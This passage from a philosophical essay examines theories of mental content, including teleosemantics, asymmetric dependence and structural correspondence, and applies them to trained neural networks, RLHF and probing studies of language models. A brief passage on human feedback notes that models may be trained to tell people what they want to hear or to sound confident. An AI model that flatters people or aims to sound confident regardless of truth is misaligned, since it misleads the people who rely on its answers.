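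For the same reason, his theory offers little to someone who thinks that plants can be mistaken about their neighbors. If a plant detects damage to a neighbor only through one airborne chemical, his theory implies that the plant's inner state means at most that the chemical is present, so the state is accurate even when the chemical comes from an experimenter's bottle.

A commenter on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?* raises the more general worry that whatever relation holds between a person's thoughts and cows also holds between those thoughts and undetached cow parts, or momentary stages of cows' lives. Asymmetric dependence doesn't obviously pick out the cow. But the commenter makes the same complaint about teleosemantics, so this gives us no reason to prefer functions.

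Fodor's theory can avoid counting theatrical smoke as a false sign of fire, because it requires asymmetric dependence to hold now. Perhaps nobody would have invented smoke machines for theaters if fires had never produced smoke, and that looks like asymmetric dependence. But if fires stopped producing smoke tonight, the machines would still work.

The river is harder to exclude. Heavy rain raises its level, and so does a fallen tree that blocks the channel. If the banks above the waterline turned to loose gravel, any extra water would drain away, and neither rain nor a fallen tree would raise the river. If instead a side channel carried water around any fallen tree, trees would no longer raise the river, but heavy rain still would. So by Fodor's conditions, a high river seems to mean "rain upstream" and to be false when a fallen tree causes it.

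We can avoid this result by imagining a reservoir that catches the extra rain, since a fallen tree would still raise the river downstream of the reservoir. But then we are again choosing how to break a connection, and Fodor needs a rule for that choice, as he does in Joan's case.

### Why is it so easy to share a structure?

Perhaps a state represents whatever shares its structure, much as a road map shares structure with the area it shows. If one dot on the map is closer to a second dot than to a third, the same is true of the towns that the dots stand for. This is a structural correspondence, a pairing of two sets of things in which a relation among the first matches a relation among the second.

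The trouble is that almost everything shares its structure with almost everything else. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, gives the example of the pebbles on Horse Guards Parade, a parade ground in London, which correspond to the settlements, mountains and rivers of India. To see how, take three pebbles and three Indian cities:

1. Pair them in any way. For example, pair pebble A with Delhi, pebble B with Agra and pebble C with Mumbai.
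2. Choose a relation among the cities, such as being north of. Delhi is north of Agra, and both are north of Mumbai.
3. Define a relation among the pebbles. One pebble "outranks" another if its city is north of the other's city.

The outranking relation among the pebbles now matches the north-of relation among the cities, although nobody has touched a pebble. Steps 2 and 3 also work for any other pairing and any other relation. There are six ways to pair three pebbles with three cities, and more than 3.6 million ways to pair ten with ten. Shea (2013) makes the same point in *Millikan's Isomorphism Requirement* about the parents and children in his son's music class. If we pair each child with an adult at random, every relation among the children will still have a counterpart among the adults.

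One could object that outranking isn't a real relation among pebbles, and require both relations to be natural ones. Shea thinks this requirement makes the theory too demanding, and we would still need a principled reason for it. It also doesn't exclude enough. If the three pebbles differ in weight, we can pair the heaviest with the northernmost city and the lightest with the southernmost. Being heavier than is a natural relation, and it now matches being north of, but the pebbles still don't represent the cities. A tree's shadow is an even harder case, because it shares the tree's outline and the tree helps cause it.

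Functions can select one correspondence from the many. Millikan has sometimes written as if structural correspondence were the basic relation in representation and function only explained error. Shea argues that in her theory function alone fixes content. He imagines bees that fly 300, 150, 100, 75 and 60 meters after dances of one, two, three, four and five waggles, so that distance falls regularly as waggles increase. But the bees could have evolved to fly 75, 300, 60, 150 and 100 meters instead. If their dances had guided them to nectar at those distances, those distances would have been the content. The regular rule has the advantage of extending to dances that no bee has performed before, but what the receivers do with a dance determines which rule applies.

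Structural correspondence doesn't explain error well either. Suppose a map of a town puts the river on the wrong side. The map doesn't share the town's structure, but it shares the structure of some possible town. If its content is whatever shares its structure, it seems to be an accurate map of somewhere else.

Cummins (1996), in *Representations, Targets, and Attitudes*, separates a representation's content from its target, the thing it is aimed at representing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who mistakes a crumpled newspaper blowing down the street for a cat. The target is the newspaper and the content is "cat," so the error is a mismatch between them. Millikan (2021), in *Review of Cummins Representations, Targets and Attitudes*, says that Cummins wanted his theory to explain what cognitive error is. The distinction does explain it, provided that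 something fixes the target.

A mapmaker's intentions fix a map's target. For a state in an animal's brain, Cummins appeals to the function of the mechanism that produced it, which might be to represent whatever is in front of the animal. So his theory still uses function to explain error, though not content, and a nonfunctionalist needs to explain both without it.

### Content that a system can't use yet

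Cummins also argues for keeping function out of content itself. In *Representation and unexploited content* (2006), he and his colleagues define unexploited content as content that a representation has but the system containing it can't currently exploit. They argue that cognitive science needs such content and that teleosemantics can't allow for it.

A driverless car that Cummins imagined in his 1996 book illustrates the idea. The car contains a card with a winding slit. As the car moves, cogs on its rear axle pull the card past a pin in the slit, and the pin turns the front wheels. If the slit has the same bends as a maze, the car gets through the maze without hitting the walls.

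The car uses only one position of the pin at a time, although the slit also matches the bends that are still ahead. Suppose the car later gets a part that checks the next stretch of the slit and slows the car before a sharp bend. The card hasn't changed, so it may seem that it already represented the bend and that the car can now use this content.

An animal might make the same kind of change by learning. Applied to learning, the argument can be spelled out like this:

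1. A system can learn to use content that one of its representations already has.
2. So the representation had that content before the system could use it.
3. According to teleosemantics, a representation has content only if selection or learning has favored some use of that content.
4. Neither can have favored a use that has never occurred.
5. So teleosemantics leaves out content that representations really have.

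Cummins and his colleagues suspect that people overlook unexploited content partly because they confuse representation with indication. A fuel warning light indicates one thing, and a driver who understands it has little more to learn from it, whereas a road map represents far more than any one driver will ever use.

Step 3 describes teleosemantics too simply. The argument is presented as independent of the differences between versions of the view, but it is much stronger against some than others. On Neander's theory, content depends on what the sender has the function of responding to. An animal's map-building system could have the function of responding to distances even if nothing in the animal uses some of them yet. A teleosemanticist could also appeal to derived functions. If a mechanism has the function of matching the layout of its surroundings, a new map has the derived function of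 matching all of that layout, including the parts the animal never visits again. The argument works better against theories on which each item of content depends on what a receiver has done with it.

### Is it content or just useful information?

Shea would reject step 1. On his theory, a structural correspondence gives a system content only if the system exploits it. This requires the following:

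- The system's processing is sensitive to the relation among its inner states.
- The matching relation in the world matters to what the system does.
- The correspondence helps to explain how the system performs its task functions.

A task function is roughly an outcome that the system can produce in varied circumstances, and that natural selection, learning, design or a contribution to the organism's survival has helped establish.

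Shea's main example is the rat's hippocampus, a part of the brain containing "place cells," each of which fires when the rat is in a particular place. As the rat explores, cells for neighboring places come to activate one another. When it rests, or is about to set off, the cells fire in sequences that match routes. Shea supposes that the rat chooses a short route by choosing a short sequence, a supposition that fits the current evidence. If so, activation between cells matches nearness between places and the rat uses that match, so activation represents nearness.

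The pebbles fail this test because nothing processes them according to their ranking. Shea also describes a correspondence in vervet alarm calls that the monkeys don't exploit. Eagles are usually higher off the ground than leopards, and leopards higher than snakes, so some relation among the three calls matches the height of the predators. But the monkeys respond to each call without comparing it with the others, so the calls don't represent anything about height.

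Shea instead describes the cases that Cummins and his colleagues have in mind as potentially exploitable correspondences, meaning that a system could easily adjust to use them. For example, before the connections between place cells develop, the cells' sensitivity to places is already useful because it lets the rat build its map. So learning does need something to work with, but it needn't be content.

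The example of fingernails supports Shea on this point. A severe illness can leave a groove across a person's nails, and the person can later learn to use the groove to estimate when they were ill. If learning to use something showed that it already had content, the groove would have had content before anyone could read it, and so would tree rings. But the groove seems to have been only a source of information. Cummins can't exclude it just by requiring that the system contain the representation, because the groove is part of the learner's body.

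The case for unexploited content is stronger when the system already uses the representation for something else. Suppose two of a rat's place cells activate each other although a wall separates the places they stand for. The rat has never needed to travel between those places, but one day it tries and runs into the wall. The best explanation seems to be that its map was wrong before it set off.

Shea can agree, because the rat was already using activation between cells to stand for nearness between places. Once it uses the relation in that general way, the relation has content even between cells that have never guided a journey. He would deny content only to relations that the rat doesn't use, such as which of two cells lies further forward in its brain. So in the convincing cases of unexploited content, the rest of the system explains the content. These cases count against the idea that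 every item of content needs its own use, but not against the claim that content depends on function somewhere in the system.

Shea's own theory relies on task functions, but a nonfunctionalist could still borrow the requirement that the system be sensitive to the relation, which excludes the pebbles without mentioning functions. They would then have to say which relations in the world matter to the system, and could do so by asking what helps it survive now. Shea comes close to this when he allows that a system like Swampman might have content even if its states had so far only helped it stay alive. He would call this a task function, so his disagreement with a nonfunctionalist here may be little more than a difference in how widely they use the word "function."

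Shea's theory also attributes content to plants less readily than standard teleosemantics does, which doesn't suit many defenders of plant content. In his view, a root that grows toward water doesn't represent the water, because it only reacts to moisture where it is. A flower that closes in the evening because the temperature drops doesn't represent the evening either. But if the flower also responds to fading light, it has two ways of detecting the same thing, and Shea thinks its inner states could well represent the time of day. By the same standard, a plant that responds to a single airborne chemical wouldn't represent damage to its neighbor, while one that combined several kinds of evidence might.

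### Could an interpreter supply the content?

The last option is to stop looking for a natural relation that fixes content. Egan distinguishes a representation's vehicle, the physical state that produces behavior, from its content. She thinks scientists who describe a vehicle as being about something in the environment are adding a gloss that connects the computation to what they want to explain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett held a related view about beliefs and desires, which he thought we need in practice to explain what people do.

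When someone enters 5 and 7 into a device that adds numbers, for example, the device goes into a certain physical state and displays "12." Nothing in its wires is intrinsically about numbers. But if we interpret its states as numbers, they follow the rules of addition, which helps us understand what the device can do.

Suppose a calculator displays "13" for 5 and 7 but the correct sum for every other pair. We can interpret it as adding and making an error, or as correctly computing an unusual function that equals 13 for that pair and the ordinary sum for every other. The physical facts fit both interpretations.

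We might prefer the first because addition is simpler, but departing from a simple pattern isn't enough for error. A planet that departs from a neat ellipse hasn't made a mistake. If we instead prefer it because someone built the device to add, the standard comes from a purpose. An interpreter can call the device wrong, but it is much harder to say why that is correct without mentioning what the device is for.

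The interpreter's view more easily limits what has content. Interpreting a tree's rings as a record of years doesn't help us understand any further what the tree does, so we have no reason to give the rings content when we explain its growth. The philosopher Robert Rupert suggests a limit that doesn't depend on observers. For him, something is a mental representation if it contributes to intelligent behavior by appearing in complex structures that the system operates on. He doesn't have to decide whether the simpler capacity that mental representations share with other things is already genuine representation.

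Shea denies that content depends on whether an observer finds it useful. He describes a thermostat that senses sunlight and temperature. On his theory, its states have content, although saying so adds little to a plain account of its parts. The correlations its states depend on and the results it produces exist whether or not anyone wants to explain them.

If content depends on explanatory interests, then a damaged plant's chemicals have content when it helps botanists to say so. A nonfunctionalist could accept this, but the result would be disappointing, because botanists could never *discover* that the chemicals had content. The view also can't apply to all content, since the interpreters' own thoughts must get their content from somewhere else. It is more plausible as an account of the states that scientists attribute to parts of a brain or a machine.

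### Does function give us content at all?

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin challenge teleosemantics from the opposite direction. They accept that organisms have states whose function is to track things in the environment, and that these states can fail, but they deny that this amounts to content. *Para uma biosemântica deflacionária* (São Paulo, 2026) quotes them as saying that content has special properties, "e.g., truth, reference, implication," which mere correlation lacks. They also deny that a correlation gains these properties by acquiring a function. A frog's signal may have the function of guiding its tongue but not of representing that there is a fly. On their view, content in the full sense appears only in creatures with certain social practices.

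Mann and Pain reply that this objection treats content as correlation plus function. They accept that it might work against Dretske and Neander, whose theories can be described that way. But on Millikan's theory, what a signal is *supposed* to correspond to can differ from what it actually correlates with. So her theory, unlike correlation alone, implies that the frog's signal is false when a shadow sets it off, and true by accident if the visual system misfires while a fly is in the right place.

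This reply seems to work for truth and falsity. Mann and Pain point out that other critics, including Tyler Burge and Michael Rescorla, ask for something more without saying clearly what.

John Haugeland was more specific. He imagined a species of bird that avoids yellow butterflies. Most poisonous butterflies are yellow, but a certain pattern of red and green stripes sets off the same reaction, and butterflies with that pattern are generally safe to eat. Haugeland argued that we can't say the whole species mistakes the stripes for yellow, because the reaction can only mean whatever normally sets it off in normal birds. He thought real representation also requires a commitment to objects behaving consistently, which lets an animal check one test against another. Mann and Pain answer that this commitment might itself be a matter of function.

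Papineau's recipe suggests a more direct answer. The birds' reaction helps them only when the butterfly is poisonous, so the reaction's content is "poisonous," not "yellow." Birds that avoid the striped butterflies are then always wrong about them, so a whole species can make the same mistake, though perhaps not the one Haugeland had in mind.

Hutto and Myin also demand intensionality, which philosophers often use to explain how a person can believe that Superman flies without believing that Clark Kent does. Mann and Pain don't try to show that a frog's signal is intensional. They argue that it needn't be, because Millikan has a different solution to such puzzles. So this part of their reply depends on whether her solution works for human beliefs, though it is hard to see why a frog's signal should have to meet a standard designed for human beliefs.

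Mann and Pain also worry that much of this dispute is verbal. Both sides agree about how the frog works, and both use functions to explain how its signal can go wrong. Hutto and Myin call the result "Ur-intentionality," a basic way of being directed at things that doesn't involve content. But neither view helps a nonfunctionalist about plants. Mann and Pain hold that a receiver can misread a cue but the cue itself can't be false, so leaked chemicals have no content. Hutto and Myin would deny them content because plants have no social practices.

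São Paulo proposes a position between these two. He separates semantic content from representation and says that a state has semantic content if it is subject to some standard of correctness, which needn't be truth. He looks for the source of these standards in the whole organism as a system that produces and maintains itself. A plant that defends itself when no insects are coming wastes its resources, so perhaps its response is incorrect in this sense. But a plant that flowers just before a frost also harms itself, and we wouldn't normally say that its flowering is false.

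## Does training give a neural network functions that fix content?

A thermometer hanging in direct sunlight may read 40 degrees when the air is at 30. The bulb is at 40 degrees, and the liquid has behaved as physics predicts. The liquid's height carries natural information about the bulb's temperature, the liquid's own volume and, less reliably, the air temperature. The reading is wrong only because someone made the thermometer to show the temperature of the air.

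A thermometer has a derived function, which comes from its designer's purpose, and philosophers usually trace its content to the same source. People also design artificial neural networks, which are programs made of many simple units joined by connections of different strengths, called weights. But engineers don't choose the weights one by one, and usually nobody has decided what a particular unit is for.

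Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary neural network called SmartCredit. It gives Lucie a credit score of 550, and her bank refuses her a mortgage. Lucie wants to know what makes "550" an assessment of her creditworthiness. One possible answer, as with the thermometer, is that the programmers wanted a program that assesses creditworthiness and trained it to match the scores human assessors had given in millions of old cases. Lucie then points to a unit in the middle of the network, whose output begins with the number 13,483, and asks what that number means. Nobody intended that unit to do anything in particular, and the bank insists that the number means nothing by itself.

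Cappelen and Dever favor externalism, the view that meaning depends partly on things outside a system, such as its history, but they think existing versions are modeled too closely on human beings. They start from the idea that SmartCredit's outputs are about risk because of its causal history, and they turn to function to explain how it applies a term like "high risk" to a particular person. If the unit in the middle means anything, its training is also the obvious place to look for the reason.

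### Is gradient descent a kind of selection?

Most networks learn by gradient descent. Programmers choose a loss, a number that is higher the worse the network's output is. For every weight, the algorithm calculates whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss. It then changes each weight slightly in whichever direction lowers the loss, and repeats this with more examples.

Suppose a network multiplies its input by a single weight. The weight starts at 1, and in the training example the input is 1 and the correct output is 3. If the loss is the square of the error, it starts at 4. Raising the weight would lower the loss, so the training algorithm raises it, say to 1.4, and the loss falls to 2.56. If each step is proportional to how steeply the loss falls as the weight rises, the next step takes the weight to 1.72 and the loss to about 1.64.

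Gradient descent changes each weight by calculating which alternative would be better, without ever producing the others. No rival weight dies out, so the process isn't much like a herd in which striped zebras outbreed plain ones. By contrast, a program that made a hundred copies of a network, altered each at random and kept the best would clearly be selecting.

*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) counts stochastic gradient descent, which uses a random sample of the training data at each step, as cumulative selection on the weights. It acknowledges that the changes are biased toward lower loss but argues that including biased searches does little harm. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) instead describes a network that begins with random weights, and training that strengthens the useful patterns among them and weakens the others. On this description, all the variation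 is present at the start, and no mechanism produces new variation on top of what has survived.

In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) treat training as a form of artificial selection. They think the crucial difference from natural selection is that training lacks random change, but argue that this doesn't matter to teleosemantics, because both processes create a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it. They seem to be right about randomness, since hearts would still be for pumping if useful mutations had been more common than harmful ones. Training's lack of rival variants is a more serious difference, because a selected-effect theory explains why one variant is there *instead of* others.

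### Which theories of function would accept training?

On Neander's definition, training gives a network no functions, because a single network whose weights change has no ancestors and no genotype. Training ten networks and copying only the best would be closer to what Neander requires. That could give an inner state a function if the state was the reason that network did best. But gradient descent would have produced the state before anyone compared the networks.

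A strict theorist can still appeal to derived functions, whether or not training is selection. The training program's general function is to lower the loss, much as the general function of the chameleon's skin mechanism is to match the background. Whatever weights the program produces could derive a function from that general one. Since programmers gave the program its function, the functions of the network's inner states would come from human purposes, as a thermometer reading's function does, but less directly.

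Garson's theory of differential retention is harder to apply. All the weights stay in the network throughout training and only their values change, so the things retained would have to be patterns of weights. These patterns would also have to compete for a common resource, which could arguably be the remaining error. Suppose one pattern would let a network recognize cats by their ears and another by their whiskers. If the ear pattern grows first and removes most of the error, little is left to strengthen the whisker pattern. This stretches the idea of a resource, though perhaps no further than Garson stretches the idea of selection when he applies it to things that don't reproduce.

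Training fits Shea's task functions much more easily. Williams (2025) applies Shea's theory to networks in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* On that theory, learning from feedback can establish a task function without any population. Gradient descent does this directly, because the loss measures the outcome and the algorithm changes the weights in response.

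On any of these theories, some features of a trained network are accidents. A unit may have kept a value from its random initialization that never affected the loss, or may have changed only because it shares connections with a useful unit. Like the redness of the heart, these features have no function. So even if training gives functions to some states, a state's presence in a trained network isn't enough to show that it has a function.

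### Is an inner state about the text or about the world?

The training of a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, begins with pre-training. The model receives a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Gradient descent then changes the weights to reduce the loss, which is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. Facts about the world affect the loss only by affecting what people have written.

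Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news hardly spreads and most people keep writing that the capital is Warsaw. A model that answers "Warsaw" then fails if its task is to name the capital, but still succeeds if its task is to predict text.

The two tasks also suggest different contents for the inner state behind the answer. If the state's only function is to help predict text, its content is roughly that "Warsaw" is likely to come next, which is still true after the capital moves. If its function is to track the world, its content is that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, which is false after the move.

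Goldstein and Levinstein argue that a state could have both functions, because tracking the world may be a means of predicting text. For example, some grasp of physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook. Biology gives their argument some support. Natural selection favors only what leads to reproduction, but hardly anyone concludes that the frog's signal is about reproduction. The signal can be about flies while helping the frog reproduce, so a state that helps a model predict text could likewise be about capitals.

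The comparison is imperfect, because the frog's snapping would stop helping it as soon as flies disappeared, while the model would go on predicting well after Warsaw stopped being the capital, for as long as people's writing stayed the same. The fact about Poland explains the model's success only through its effect on the text, which gives some reason to think the state is about the text.

But a model might predict text better by keeping track of facts separately. Williams suggests that, to continue a passage by someone who is bad at geography, a model could start from the actual capital and then adjust its answer away from the truth. A state that stood for the actual capital would then be useful even when the model's output was false. Alternatively, the model might rely only on which words tend to occur together. For Australia, the first method would start from Canberra, but the second might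 favor "Sydney," which may well occur more often with "Australia" than "Canberra" does. Both methods are compatible with the same training, so the training objective alone doesn't determine what the inner states are about.

The same problem arises for structural correspondence. Abdou and colleagues found in 2021 that the names of similar colors produce somewhat similar patterns of activity in text-only models. Williams points out that people also use the names of similar colors in similar sentences. The models may be exploiting only a match between their states and the use of color words, in which case the match with the colors themselves is a side effect.

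Agreement between networks also doesn't settle what their states are about. Huh and colleagues (2024) proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that large networks organize their inputs in increasingly similar ways because they are all approaching the structure of a single reality. The evidence comes from checking whether inputs that are similar for one network are also similar for another. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) object that such comparisons can't establish what a state represents or when it is in error. Two thermometers in the same patch of sunlight will also agree. Landau and Keren also cite Gröger and colleagues (2026), who found that larger networks offer more opportunities for accidental matches. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, many of the reported similarities disappeared, though some more local ones remained.

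### Can human feedback tie a model to the world?

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how a system that handles only text could have states with a meaning of their own. They compare the problem to learning Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, an example they take from Stevan Harnad. They argue that some language models can overcome this problem, and that having cameras or a body is neither necessary nor sufficient to overcome it.

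Grindrod (2024) reports in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument sets two conditions for content. A state needs a causal or informational link to the thing it is about, and the system needs a function that involves the world. Text can supply the link, since we can think about Aristotle even though we know of him only through what others have said and written. The function is harder to find. Patrick Butlin argued in 2021 that predicting words concerns only relations among words, though he has since modified his view. Coelho Mollo and Millière seem sympathetic to this doubt about pre-training, but think that other features of some models can supply the function.

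Reinforcement learning from human feedback usually follows pre-training. People compare a model's responses and say which they prefer. A second network learns to predict these preferences, and its scores guide further changes to the model's weights. If people prefer true answers, the process favors states that help produce true answers. Williams agrees that this can give a model the task of tracking the truth, since false answers are then less likely to last, partly because they are false.

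One objection is that people can reward only what seems true to them. Goldstein and Levinstein describe language models as trained to predict text and then "to tell people what they want to hear," though they defend the view that models represent the world. If the people giving feedback haven't heard about Kraków, they will keep approving of "Warsaw." But occasional mistakes don't matter much, just as an occasional speck of dirt doesn't change what the frog's signal means. The functions of the model's states depend on why people generally approved of its answers. If they looked the answers up, truth is a large part of the explanation. If they went by how confident the answers sounded, the training gave the model's states the function of making answers sound confident.

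Grindrod objects on different grounds that it would be odd if human feedback, a relatively marginal procedure, determined whether a model has content, when models already performed impressively after pre-training alone. But a small amount of selection can be enough to give a trait a new function, as when feathers that had evolved for insulation became feathers for flight. If human feedback keeps a state in place because the state leads to true answers, it doesn't matter much that pre-training built it. Developers can also vary the amount of feedback, so the procedure may not be marginal in every model.

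Grindrod also points out that a model could learn to predict text in an artificial language whose words referred to nothing, so successful prediction doesn't require states about the world. But a model trained on ordinary text could still have such states, because ordinary text, unlike the artificial text, has patterns that depend on the world.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model can acquire a standard of correctness from examples in a user's prompt, or learn the rules of a game such as tic-tac-toe from records of play. Games are a promising case because whether a move is legal doesn't depend on what people usually write. Examples in a prompt fit less well with theories based on a history of feedback, because they leave the model's weights unchanged. They might still give a state a derived function if training has given the model a general ability to carry out whatever task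 the examples illustrate.

*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks whether language models could be just as successful without any such connection to the world. This is a fair question for anyone who attributes content to a model only because it performs well. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument also depends on the training history, but that history shows at most that training would have favored states that tracked the world, not that the model developed them.

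### Do the words bring their own meaning?

Grindrod concludes that we should ask about the words a model produces rather than about its inner states. An ant that happens to trace a sentence in the sand hasn't used the words in it, but a model's words are different because it produces them as a result of how people have used them.

Grindrod relies partly on Millikan's theory of language, which says that a word belongs to a lineage and that people keep reproducing the word because it does something useful for both speakers and hearers. Grindrod also borrows Gareth Evans's distinction between people who have direct dealings with the thing a name refers to and people who only pick up the name and the information that goes with it. Everyone alive is in the second group for the name "Aristotle." Language models are in the second group for every name they use, but that doesn't prevent the names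 from referring.

Grindrod doesn't extend this to a simple program that chooses each word by looking only at the previous one, because that program isn't sensitive to why people use the words. It is unclear why that sensitivity should matter, since a photocopy of a train timetable keeps the timetable's meaning even though the photocopier lacks it too. Grindrod makes it plausible that a model's sentences have content, and that this content depends on functions that words have among people. But sentences could have that sort of content even if nothing inside the model did, so we still wouldn't know what Lucie's 13,483 means.

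### Would a function be enough?

Some philosophers would say that even a state with the right function may lack content. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, distinguishes natural information from statistical encoding, in which a system's states capture patterns in its data. For full content, Wu also requires that the system use the state in a way that is sensitive to what the state is about, and that a mismatch with the world be a failure within the system's own organization, not just in an observer's opinion. Wu thinks language models don't clearly meet this standard.

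A false answer may have no further effect on a network whose weights no longer change. But a frog that snaps at dirt may not register any failure either, and teleosemanticists still count its signal as false. A standard that requires a system to detect its own errors would exclude many of the simple creatures that teleosemantics is meant to cover.

Wu also argues that teleosemantics can't explain how a system first comes to have content, because the theory appeals to systems already organized to use states as representations. A teleosemanticist could answer that training starts from random weights and that we can describe the loss without mentioning the content of any inner state. An inner state would then acquire its content from what training retained it for, much as later alarm calls might acquire theirs through selection on earlier calls that had no content.

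Even if a network's states have content, it doesn't follow that the network is conscious or can be wronged. A thermometer reading has content, but that is no reason to worry about the thermometer's welfare. Coelho Mollo and Millière say they aren't claiming that language models understand anything or have mental properties. Goldstein and Levinstein note that desires may matter to whether something can be harmed, but that consciousness may be necessary too. They think desires require stable dispositions to act as well as representations, and that the evidence about such dispositions in language models is inconclusive.

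### Three networks and a black dog

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner has a small neural network, and engineers train it in houses where all the carpets are dark and all the bare floors are pale. The training rewards the robot for collecting dust, and it learns to slow down on carpet, which holds more. When something dark is ahead, the network enters an inner state, D, which makes the robot slow down.

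A second robot has never been trained, but a memory fault fills its network with random numbers that happen to match the trained robot's weights exactly. This is a robot version of Swampman, and just as unlikely. A network with 150,000 weights that could each take only two values would have 2^150,000 possible settings. Copying the trained robot's file would easily produce the same weights, but not by chance, since the copy would have them because training had favored them in the original.

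A third robot goes through the ordinary training, which includes no dogs, and then moves to a house where a black dog is asleep on a pale floor. D occurs, the robot slows down, and the dog has time to get out of the way.

The table applies the theories to these cases. For the theories of function, it uses an account of content like Papineau's, based on what makes the response succeed, so D means "carpet." On Neander's account, D would mean something more like "dark surface," so it would also be correct in front of the dog.

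| | Trained robot at a carpet | Same weights by chance, at a carpet | Trained robot at a black dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neander's definition of function, without derived functions | No content | No content | No content |
| Functions derived from designers' purposes | "Carpet," correct | No content | "Carpet," false |
| Garson's differential retention, if it covers training | "Carpet," correct | No content | "Carpet," false |
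| Shea's task functions | "Carpet," correct | No settled content at first | "Carpet," false |
| Content without function, based on present benefits | "Carpet," correct | "Carpet," correct | "Carpet or dog," correct |

Landau and Keren report that Shea thinks Swampman could acquire content by learning, but the second robot can't learn if its weights are fixed. Someone could still buy it to clean their carpets, and that purpose might give it a function, just as a stone gets a function when somebody uses it as a paperweight.

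If nonfunctional content is allowed, the second robot has some content instead of none. This is attractive to engineers because the first two robots will behave identically, and the same explanation of how they do so seems to apply to both. Allowing nonfunctional content also changes the answer for the third robot. If training fixes the content of D, D is false in front of the dog because there is no carpet there, and it helps only by luck, whereas D is correct if present benefits fix its content.

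But the nonfunctionalist gets this result by adding the dog to what D means, much as the crude causal theory added foxes to what Joan's state meant. If slowing down for a puddle also turned out to be useful, the content would have to include puddles. A theory based on training can justify leaving out both, since neither helped shape the robot's response.

Language models that have only been pre-trained are real counterparts of the third robot. People can use them to answer questions about capitals, although their training never rewarded true answers as such. Suppose the state that leads such a model to output "Warsaw" has only ever had the function of predicting words. A teleosemanticist would then say that the state is about words, and that any content about Poland belongs to the sentence the user reads. A nonfunctionalist could say that the state itself is now about Poland, because it is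 helping someone learn a fact about Poland.

In that case, though, the user itself benefits. A plant that responds to a leaked chemical may survive because of that response, so a nonfunctionalist can say what counts as a benefit without mentioning anyone's purposes. The robot doesn't benefit from collecting dust, nor does the model from naming capitals. These outcomes count as successes because the people who design or use the systems want them, or because training rewarded them. Without such wants or rewards, the robot with chance weights merely moves more slowly over dark surfaces, and it is hard to say why that would ever be a mistake.

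## How can one tell whether a neural network uses the information it carries?

The robot's state D was easy to interpret because the example specified what caused it and what it did. In a real network, researchers see only the activity of its units, a long list of numbers for each input. They mainly use two kinds of test to find out how those numbers relate to carpets or capital cities.

A probe is a small model that researchers train to predict a property of the input from the network's internal activity. For example, they might record a language model's activity on thousands of sentences, label each sentence as past or present tense, and train the probe on some of them. If the probe then gets the tense right for sentences it hasn't seen, the activity carries information about tense.

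In an intervention, researchers change the network's activity and measure the effect on its output. They might set one unit to zero, or shift the activity toward the pattern that usually goes with the past tense. If the output changes in a way that makes sense for tense, the network was probably using that information.

A probe can detect information that a network doesn't use, just as a stethoscope picks up heart sounds that carry information the body doesn't use. If someone could silence the heart without changing how it pumps, the patient's blood would circulate as before.

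Neither test shows that a state has a selected-effect function. Even a successful intervention shows only what the state contributes now, which is closer to a causal-role function. A claim about selected-effect function needs three steps, each with its own evidence:

1. The information is present. A successful probe can show this.
2. The network uses the information. This takes an intervention whose effect on the output fits the information in question.
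3. The network uses it because training favored that use. This takes evidence about the training, for example that the use lowered the loss while the weights were still changing.

The last step also assumes that training can give a network functions, which not every theory of function allows.

### Is there a map inside a language model?

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for information about places and dates in language models, mainly the Llama 2 family, which newer models have far surpassed. They gave the models the names of 39,585 places around the world, such as Los Angeles and the Caspian Sea, and recorded the activity at the last token of each name. They trained a probe to predict each place's latitude and longitude from that activity. Other datasets covered places in the United States and New York City, the death years of historical figures,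 and the dates of songs, movies, books and news headlines.

Their probe was linear, meaning it multiplies each number in the activity by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Simple probes are useful because, as *Pareto Probing* (2020) explains, a very complex one may largely learn the task itself, and its accuracy would then show little about the network. More flexible probes did only slightly better on places around the world.

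For the largest model, with 70 billion parameters, the probe's R² was 0.91 on places it hadn't seen. An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than always guessing the average. The R² was 0.84 for historical figures but only 0.36 for places in New York City, many of which are obscure.

Even 0.91 doesn't show that the model has anything like a map. Suppose the model only encodes which country each place is in. The probe could learn roughly where each country lies from its training labels, and then put every French town in the middle of France. The geography would then be in the probe rather than the model.

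To test this, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one country, then tested them on that country. They measured error as the share of places that the probe put closer to the target's true location than it put the target itself, so random guessing scores 0.5. In the largest model, leaving out a country raised the average error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes generally placed the missing country correctly relative to the others but got its absolute position wrong. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model itself encodes space, since it might instead represent regions that don't follow national borders.

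### What happened when they changed the activity

Gurnee and Tegmark then looked for single units, or neurons, whose weights closely matched what the probe had learned. In the model with 7 billion parameters, they found a neuron whose activity correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, movies and books. They gave the model the name of a famous work and its creator, followed by "was written in 19", so that the next digit would indicate the decade. Holding this one neuron at different values was enough to change the model's prediction for a song, a movie and a book.

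They also set four neurons to zero, one at a time, while the model predicted text from Wikipedia, and listed the ten passages where each change worsened the predictions most. One passage described Mount Etna as "one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe." With one of the "space neurons" set to zero, the loss on "Europe" rose by 1.97. If they used natural logarithms, as is standard, the probability the model gave to "Europe" fell by a factor of about seven.

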